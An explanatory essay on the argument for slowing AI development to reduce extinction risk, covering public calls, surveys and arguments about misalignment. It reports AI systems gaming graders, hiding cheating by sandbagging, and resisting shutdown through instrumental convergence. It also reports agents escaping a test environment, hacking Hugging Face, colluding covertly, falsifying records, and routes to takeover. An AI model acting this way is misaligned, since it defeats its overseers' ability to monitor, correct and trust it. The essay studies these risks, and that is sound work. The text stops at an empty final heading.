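# Extinction Risk, the Case for Slowing AI Development, and What It Implies for Regulation

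## What the argument says and who makes it

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that could do most of the intellectual work people now do. Some researchers, campaigners and company executives argue that AI development should slow down, because a highly capable system that its makers cannot control might kill everyone, and a slower pace would give researchers more time to learn how to prevent that. In 2022 few people argued for this in public, even among those who feared that AI might kill everyone. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading companies, had endorsed a version of the argument, though one much milder than the case some campaigners make for a halt. Part of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different proposals.

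### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Neither term has a settled definition. Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on most cognitive tasks. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), probably the best-known pessimists, avoid the term "AGI" altogether because people disagree so much about its meaning.

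An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Misalignment does not require malice or any other feeling. A chess program "wants" to win only in the sense that it reliably defends its pieces and sets traps, and a misaligned AI would want things in the same sense.

Extinction means the death of all humans. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Both are existential catastrophes, a term that covers any permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A person can think disempowerment is likely and extinction unlikely, but people who give a single figure for "doom" often don't make clear which they mean.

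Slowing lowers the rate at which AI capabilities improve, pausing stops the improvement for a time, and banning forbids it permanently or until some condition is met. Since the summer of 2026, the industry's word for slowing has been "pacing". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also expects rapid progress to continue, but "slower than it otherwise could be". Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, attributes the preference for pacing over pausing to a collective fatalism. If someone will invent the technology sooner or later, the reasoning goes, an indefinite pause is impractical, and the most one can hope for is to slow development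 enough to get safeguards in place first.

The three categories can overlap. For example, a law could require companies to pass a safety test before training a stronger model. That law would slow companies down if they could pass the test with some effort, but it would be a ban if nobody knew how to pass it.

### The argument, step by step

Its supporters rarely set the argument out in full. Written as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

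1. Companies may build AGI soon.
2. It may be misaligned and kill everyone.
3. That loss would outweigh the benefits that a delay postpones.
4. Extra time lowers the risk.
5. Companies and states will not slow down enough unaided.
6. So regulation should slow them.

The claim that AGI may be near is based partly on what AI companies say they are doing. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, report that Altman wants a "true automated researcher" by March 2028, and that Amodei suggested in January 2026 that Anthropic might be one or two years from a point where one generation of AI builds the next by itself. They also cite a simple forecast by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, in which AI does more than 99% of the tasks in AI research by 2032. Executives have reasons to exaggerate, and the trend behind the forecast may not continue, but the argument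 depends only on the possibility that AGI is near.

These goals matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that builds better AI, which then does that research faster. If this happens quickly, there might be little time between a system that researchers can safely study and one they cannot stop.

The middle premises need to be read together, though readers often separate them, because the case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk. The size of the risk alone settles little. Let Δp be the reduction in the probability of extinction from a delay, L the value lost if everyone dies, and C the value lost by delaying. Waiting is worthwhile when Δp × L > C. There is no reason to wait if the risk is 20% and no amount of time would reduce it, but halving a 2% risk may be a strong reason to wait a year. So a person who thinks catastrophe unlikely can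 favour a short slowdown, even though someone very frightened of AI may see no point in one.

Premise 5 describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever its rivals do, even if all would prefer that everybody slowed. Martin thinks the leading companies see their position this way, and points to the money involved, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports the same view from outside experts. A company that slowed alone would fall behind less careful rivals and would have no way to check that they were slowing too.

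Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The argument also assumes that regulation would slow the dangerous work wherever it goes on, without creating a larger danger. Some of the most serious objections are to this unstated assumption.

### The public calls, 2022 to 2026

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made an early case for slowing AI development in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). Grace observed that people who feared extinction had mostly dismissed slowing as hopeless, yet were enthusiastic about the equally daunting task of designing a safe superintelligence. Grace used "slowing" to cover spending less money on AI in general, shifting people and funds from riskier work to safer work, and halting certain kinds of system until their builders could be confident in them.

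Grace answered the objection that nobody can hold back a valuable technology by listing technologies that people have held back, including human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A bacteria. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example shows that restraint happens, but also that it can lead to many deaths, which is what opponents of a slowdown worry about.

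The first mass appeal came three months later. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but no moratorium followed.

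On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should make it a priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, as with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The statement did not commit signatories to slowing development, which may be why people building the technology could sign it.

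Yudkowsky and Soares went much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They hold that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The "if" in the title is deliberate. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that the last part of the book is about how humanity could stop in time. Kraus writes that they propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence.

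The Future of Life Institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which a broader coalition released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and strong public support. The signatories included Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the list has since grown to 134,015 names. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety, though a campaigning group's own poll deserves some caution. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it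 as a demand for adequate safety measures. By the definitions above, it is a ban with conditions for lifting it, and it does not cover narrower AI tools.

In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the companies. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other firms, including the code-sharing site Hugging Face. A week later 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research might soon accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competitive pressure kept any one company or country from slowing alone. These warnings are close to premises 2 and 5 above, though they don't use the word "extinction". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reprinted and endorsed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to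 Pace*.

The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down later, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They were a small minority, but many were senior. Soares found the wording evasive and remarked that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, it would be closed at once. Altman was moving in the same direction as the employees. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

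On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Coxon said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning.

Four days later, Amodei called for an actual slowdown in an essay published at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the responses that day. Within about an hour Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the developer of the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. "that we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct that evening. Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023,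 but he thinks today's models are worth taking the time to study. He proposed three steps: giving outside safety assessors employee-like access inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democracies, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI soon did the same. None of the four said how fast development should go, and Berkowitz was right to wonder whether they agreed on what "slow" means.

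### Who rejects what

Some opponents deny that AGI is close. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan as calling the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". By September 2026 Sacks was raising different objections, that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up and that the companies might be seeking rules that favour them.

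A larger group doubts that AI would kill everyone. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a libertarian review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, dismisses their case as "a daisy chain of thought experiments". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the whole idea a story that the AI industry has imposed. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". Kraus is more careful and treats the question as open, because nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system could defeat humanity, or how the world will change before such a system exists.

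Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects instead that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. Researchers and advocates in the field known as "AI ethics" hold a similar view, and many of them also want regulation, though for other reasons. The objection does not strictly contradict any of the premises, because present harms and a future extinction could both be real, and a warning can be true even if it serves the speaker's interests.

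Accelerationists, who fear that AI is moving too slowly, give more weight to what people would lose from a delay. Grace acknowledged that this view is tempting. She wrote that if advanced AI could bring very long and healthy lives, getting it later would be fine for future generations but could mean that people now alive just miss it.

Other critics doubt that time would help. Grace recorded several versions of this objection, including that a delay only postpones the same death by a few years and that safety research works best just before the dangerous systems arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares want all work toward superintelligence to stop, but they also think the problem is so far beyond present knowledge that a modest slowdown would probably not be enough.

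Some technology leaders resent the suggestion that their companies cannot ensure safety on their own, according to an Associated Press report on ABC News. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, and Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

Some people may accept much of this argument and still resist its conclusion. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), read Amodei's essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. Others fear that China would overtake a slower America. For that reason, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows. Fist and Khan take a middle position. They want the government to prepare now to restrict the riskiest automated AI research, but to act only if the danger proves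 serious.

### The word "doomer"

"Doomer" is a label for someone who worries that AI will cause extinction or a comparable disaster. People who dismiss the worry, such as Sacks, use it most, but journalists use it too. The label covers people with very different beliefs. Some think extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it, and Altman put himself in this group by signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Others, such as Yudkowsky, think extinction is close to certain on the present course.

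Many people who are called "doomers" dislike the word, and *some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why. Outsiders chose the name, and it echoes the sneer in "OK boomer". It also turns a belief, which evidence might change, into an identity that a person has to defend. The word is vague too. The writer had taken it to mean someone who puts the chance of disaster above about 80%, but asked a few people at a party and got several different definitions. The post suggests saying "AI pessimist" or spelling out what the person believes.

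The label also carries a stigma. Qureshi writes in a 2026 podcast summary that it has become the lowest-status label a person can have in Silicon Valley, where it is shorthand for a pessimist who has little drive and distrusts technology. Amodei complains of accusations of "doomerism" even though he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

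## How a misaligned AI could cause human extinction

The claim that a misaligned AI could kill everyone depends on several others. Training would have to give a system goals that its developers did not intend, and those goals would have to lead it to seek power over people. It would then have to succeed, probably with the help of many copies of itself. Even then, people could survive under its control, so extinction would require a further cause. Most critics accept some of these claims and dispute one in particular, so this section considers each separately.

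### Goals that nobody wrote

Developers train modern AIs rather than writing goals into their code. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and train it to predict human writing. They then set it tasks, score its attempts and adjust the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra imagined extending this method until one network had mastered tasks as different as software development and novel-writing. She argued that the likely result would be an AI takeover unless developers took specific precautions.

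Training rewards an AI's behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. For example, a student who loves history and one who only wants good marks may hand in equally good essays, but their different goals show when nobody is marking their work.

Sometimes the score used in training is wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the term "specification gaming" for cases where a system technically satisfies its instructions but violates their intention. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for minimizing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and that put a bucket over its head. In other cases the score is fine, but the system learns to pursue something that was only correlated with it in training. One agent that had practised opening chests with keys learned to pursue the keys as well. In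 an environment with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced AI from such failures. The agents were very simple, and a system trained on most of what humans have written has a far better grasp of what people mean. Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model can understand what people want without acting on it, so its answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about its goals.

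A July 2026 experiment by researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research is more informative. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether a model was trying to do what its developers intended or to satisfy its grader, the automated process that scores it in training. These aims lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers separated them by changing what the model believed.

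Researchers took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed to increase capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

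A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. With no invented documents, it broke the promise close to 87% of the time. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though its strength varied from test to test.

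This is good evidence that training for capability can teach a model to follow its grader rather than its developers, even when it can clearly tell what the developers want. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because safety training might have changed the result and the researchers limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A model that pursues high scores also won't necessarily try to take control of the world.

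### Why almost any goal might favour power

The usual reason for expecting an AI with a strange goal to cause trouble for people is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for nearly any goal. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to acquire computers and prevent its own shutdown. In the best-known statement of the idea, from 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably seek such things.

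Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put this on a mathematical footing in 2021. They measured an agent's power in a situation s by how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over the different rewards it might care about:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the value of the best plan that starts from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the researchers subtract because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible rewards, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. They proved that if situation A offers all the options of situation B and possibly more, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards make A more powerful than B as make B more powerful than A. Shutdown offers only one option, which is to stay off.

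Suppose, as a simplified example, that an agent will end up in one of three states, one of which is "off", and that it values them at 1, 2 and 3 in some order. "Off" has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and the agent does better by staying on in the other four. With a hundred states, it would do better by staying on in 99% of the possible orders.

Thorstad replies by replacing the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent only counts sheep and from which it can never return. If we count states as the theorem does, most agents would choose to go there, and the shutdown problem would disappear. If that seems silly, because any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states was never a good guide to how agents would treat shutdown. The theorem also covers all possible agents, while the risk depends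 on the few that training produces. These objections seem right, and they make the theorem weak evidence about real AI.

Thorstad's broader objection is that an agent can find something useful without being willing to go to extremes to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The case for extinction therefore requires AIs that would not just find power useful, but would want it so much, or care so little about people, that they would disempower humanity to get it.

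That is a fair statement of what the argument needs, but the disagreement then returns to training. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of values he already has. Developers cannot yet check whether an AI will have such values and hold them firmly when a great deal is at stake.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

Suppose an AI has a goal that its developers would want to correct, and it knows this. If it misbehaves while it is weak, they will retrain it or shut it down, so it does better by behaving well until they can no longer stop it. Grey and Segerie describe this as a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems aligned during training and reveals other priorities once it is deployed and capable enough.

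The idea assumes a lot about the AI, which would need goals that reach far into the future, an accurate picture of its own situation, and the ability to keep up the pretence through every test. Still, a weaker form of the behaviour already exists. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which gained access to a task's answers without permission and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Concealing a cheat is very different from concealing a plan to take over, but it requires some of the same skills.

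This would make the risk hard to measure. If a model can detect that it is being tested, passing the test is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Training it to stop misbehaving may not help either, since it might only learn what its graders look for. Højmark and colleagues used training to plant invented beliefs, rather than describing the grader's wishes in the instructions, partly because capable models can recognise such a set-up as a test.

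### Many copies at machine speed

The worry is that many copies of a misaligned AI could together overpower humanity, though a single program in a data centre could not. A company that has trained a model can run many copies at once, and they can work day and night, write far faster than people and share everything they learn.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain how this might turn into physical power. Large groups of AGI systems could do most kinds of work and speed up research, which would bring an economic and technological lead, and eventually a military one. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus mostly on countries that control AGI, and doubt that the first to build it would necessarily gain such an advantage. The same doubt applies to AIs acting on their own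 behalf. New weapons and factories take materials, experiments and months of physical work, much of which still needs people. Humans would also have other AIs on their side, and would fight back if they noticed what was happening.

Another possible obstacle is that AIs might not work together, since copies of one model could have different instructions and different models could have different goals. But two pieces of evidence from 2026 suggest that unplanned cooperation, or at least imitation, happens more easily than one might have hoped.

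Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to study how cheating spreads between them. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and would fail correct code. They were instructed not to write code that tricked the test. In the basic version, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated when they saw that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, and 4% cheated when they saw only honest work.

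Catching the cheats helped less than one would expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheats cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The spread had limits. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating a good deal. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models in the study, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Copying a teammate's shortcut is also very different from plotting against humanity. But the results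 mean that a model can look safe on its own and behave badly in a group, and companies increasingly use agents in groups.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026 happened while the company was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. The models escaped the test environment, hacked Hugging Face, communicated through channels they had no permission to use, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. Nobody had told them to do this or deliberately made them prone to cheating. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

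Cotra took part in an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping misaligned AI under control. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

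Cotra writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She thinks frontier agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company within another six months. She suggests that they could then draw newer models into their group and weaken the company's security. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the development of future systems. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems too. This route avoids some of the physical obstacles, because people would build the factories and weapons and hand over control themselves.

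Her 50% is a personal impression, and there is no way to measure such a distance. The agents were trying to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking lasting power. Some refused to take part and called the hacking unethical. OpenAI also found that the set-up of its public ChatGPT product can make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure, and that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. On the other hand, the incident shows that large numbers of agents can organise themselves against their developers' wishes, a possibility that was mostly confined to thought experiments before July.

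### From takeover to death

A takeover, in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power, need not kill everyone. There are two main reasons to think that it might.

AIs might kill people deliberately because people could resist a takeover or try to reverse it later. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" at its rear. It adds that people might build another AI, which could be a more dangerous rival than they are.

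AIs might also kill people as a side effect, much as farmers can kill birds by clearing a forest. If AIs tried to build as many factories, computers and power stations as possible, they might use up the land, heat the oceans or take the planet apart for materials.

Ryan Greenblatt accepts both possibilities but thinks extinction is the less likely outcome. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he argues that keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually gather from space. An AI that cared about people even very slightly, perhaps as a result of its training, might therefore spare them, possibly in shelters on a ruined Earth. Greenblatt also takes seriously the stranger possibility that an AI might spare people because it expects to meet aliens who care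 about humans and would reward it for keeping them alive.

He thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for instance because the AIs were impatient or competing with each other. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives about a 70% chance that AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough. After further adjustments, he puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%. He adds about 5% for killing during the takeover and 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

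This comes to roughly a 25% chance of extinction if AIs take over. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt guesses that about 35% of people would die on average. A takeover would therefore kill around half of the people alive in expectation (25% from extinction plus 26% from the other cases). He calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and the figures are only guesses, but they make it easy to see where someone else would disagree.

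One reader of the notes put the chance that AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%, rather than 85%. The reader argued that developers would have to get alignment mostly right to make an AI care about people in the right way, and that there would then probably be no takeover. If developers got it only partly right, the AI might care about something that resembles people, such as simulated humans who praise it all day. This is a serious problem for Greenblatt's estimate, and his best defence is probably that an AI could care enough to spare people without caring enough to leave them in charge. Powerful humans have often treated other people and animals that way.

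Greenblatt does not think the difference between a 10% and a 90% chance of extinction should change what people do, since survivors of a takeover would still have lost control of their future. That is reasonable if the long-run future matters most. The difference matters more when comparing deaths from a takeover with deaths from a delay, because a takeover might kill half the world's population or all of it. People could also lose control gradually, without a takeover.

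### Near-certainty and a chain of premises

Yudkowsky and Soares expect any superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who had many children but produced people who use contraception. They think training will likewise leave an AI with a mix of strange drives, and that hardly any of the ways to arrange the world to satisfy those drives would include living humans. In their view, nobody would survive a failed first attempt to learn from it and try again.

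In April 2021, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table shows his probabilities at the time and their running product.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
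| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This ends with nearly all of humanity permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the answer to 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Both figures predate ChatGPT and are best read as examples of the method. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain would multiply only the other four, which gives about 10% with his original numbers.

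Carlsmith's original 5% estimate covers any permanent disempowerment that wrecks humanity's future, not just extinction. If one takeover in four kills everyone, as Greenblatt guesses, that estimate implies a little over a 1% chance of extinction. Carlsmith also differs from Yudkowsky and Soares partly because they address a different question. They say what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, while he also had to account for the chance that nobody would build sufficiently powerful AI by 2070.

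Some people think Carlsmith's method makes the answer too low, because multiplying many probabilities quickly produces a small number. Even if each of his premises were 90% likely, the product would be only 53%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes the report for asking what would have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, rather than what would have to go right for humanity to become safe. Soares had a similar objection.

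Suppose ten developers each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing control of it. The chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Carlsmith recognised that a long chain of premises can make an estimate of risk too low, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. But a list of things that must go right to avoid catastrophe can make the estimate too high, because it is easy to add items to the list. Neither method can replace an argument about how hard alignment is.

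Carlsmith disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about what kind of AI developers need to build. His *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) grants that strange drives would be dangerous in a system that pursued long-term goals with extreme force, and that in such a system even fairly human drives would be dangerous if they had small flaws. But he thinks that developers, especially while AI is only moderately capable, can instead aim for an AI that reliably refuses to deceive people or resist shutdown, even if it has some odd preferences.

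Customers want AIs that carry out long, difficult projects without supervision, and companies make money by supplying them. The agents in the July incident were dangerous largely because they would not give up. If commercial pressure keeps favoring such persistence, the first systems that can take over may be more like the ones Yudkowsky and Soares fear than the ones Carlsmith hopes for.

### Messy minds and slow adoption

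In January 2026, eight months before his call for a slowdown, Amodei criticised the standard picture of an AI that single-mindedly seeks power. He argued that pessimists treat a loose argument about incentives as a proof. They assume an AI will pursue one coherent goal and calculate everything else from it, but the models Anthropic studies are psychologically much more complicated and seem to draw on a range of characters learned from human writing.

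The July incident supports Amodei's picture to some extent. Copies of the same model reacted differently to the same opportunity, and some refused on moral grounds, though those that refused did not prevent the attack. A model like this would probably not drift towards world domination simply because power is useful. But, as Amodei himself thought, it could become dangerous in other ways, such as by learning from science fiction that AIs are supposed to rebel. The objection is a good reason to reject near-certainty of catastrophe, but it offers little comfort to anyone who thinks the chance is 10%.

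Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from the power people give it. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, and that a system has to prove itself in less important decisions long before anyone lets it make important ones. An AI that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at that earlier stage. In their view, the best protection is to control what AI can do in the world, and there is no need to assume that a very capable system will escape every control.

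This argument is persuasive for hospitals, banks and armies, which have good reasons to be careful, but less so for AI companies. They give their newest models access to company computers well before anyone outside can use those models. The July incident happened in such a setting, and the main model involved was one OpenAI had never meant to release. A trial period also offers little protection against a system that behaves well because it is being tested.

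Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had left out ordinary precautions, that the damage was limited, and that the company has since tightened its controls. People usually make a technology safer by correcting failures in this way, and Carlsmith also expected early failures to lead to corrections. But this works only if people can see the failures and survive them. Cotra is not sure there will be another warning this clear. In July the agents were already experimenting with ways to falsify records of their actions. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, but the same methods could have misled the people who later read those records.

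## How likely experts think extinction is

Published estimates of the chance that AI will end in disaster range from below 0.01%, the figure Grey and Segerie list for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Much of that gap is real disagreement, but some comes from people answering different questions. One person may mean the death of everyone by 2100, and another any permanent loss of control, whenever it happens.

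### Surveys of AI researchers

The most familiar figure, a median of 5%, comes from AI Impacts. In October 2023 the group questioned researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Most of them answered one of three similar questions, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results:

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
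|---|---|---|---|
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that this happens within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

All of these estimates cover permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so someone who thought extinction impossible and permanent disempowerment 5% likely would have answered 5%. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers, which lets campaigners quote 16% and sceptics 5% from the same data. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%.

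The median in the third row is twice the median in the first, but it should be no higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome in the first row. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the gap, and a smaller survey in 2022 produced the same two medians. The most likely reason is that the third question describes a cause, which makes the outcome easier to imagine. If a change of wording can double the typical answer, many respondents probably had no settled estimate before AI Impacts asked them.

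Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suspect that AI Impacts' survey is biased towards alarm, partly because the group has links to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that at least 95% of respondents answered a question about extinction, so the figures do not come from a worried few who chose to answer it. That is a good reply to one form of the criticism, but most of the researchers AI Impacts invited never took part. The group found that different kinds of researcher responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but within each kind, worried researchers may still have been more likely to respond.

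These answers are also three years old and predate the agents that attacked Hugging Face. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but Kauk was still using the 2023 answers as the benchmark in November 2026. The newer polls are smaller or reached quite different people.

### Forecasters and specialists

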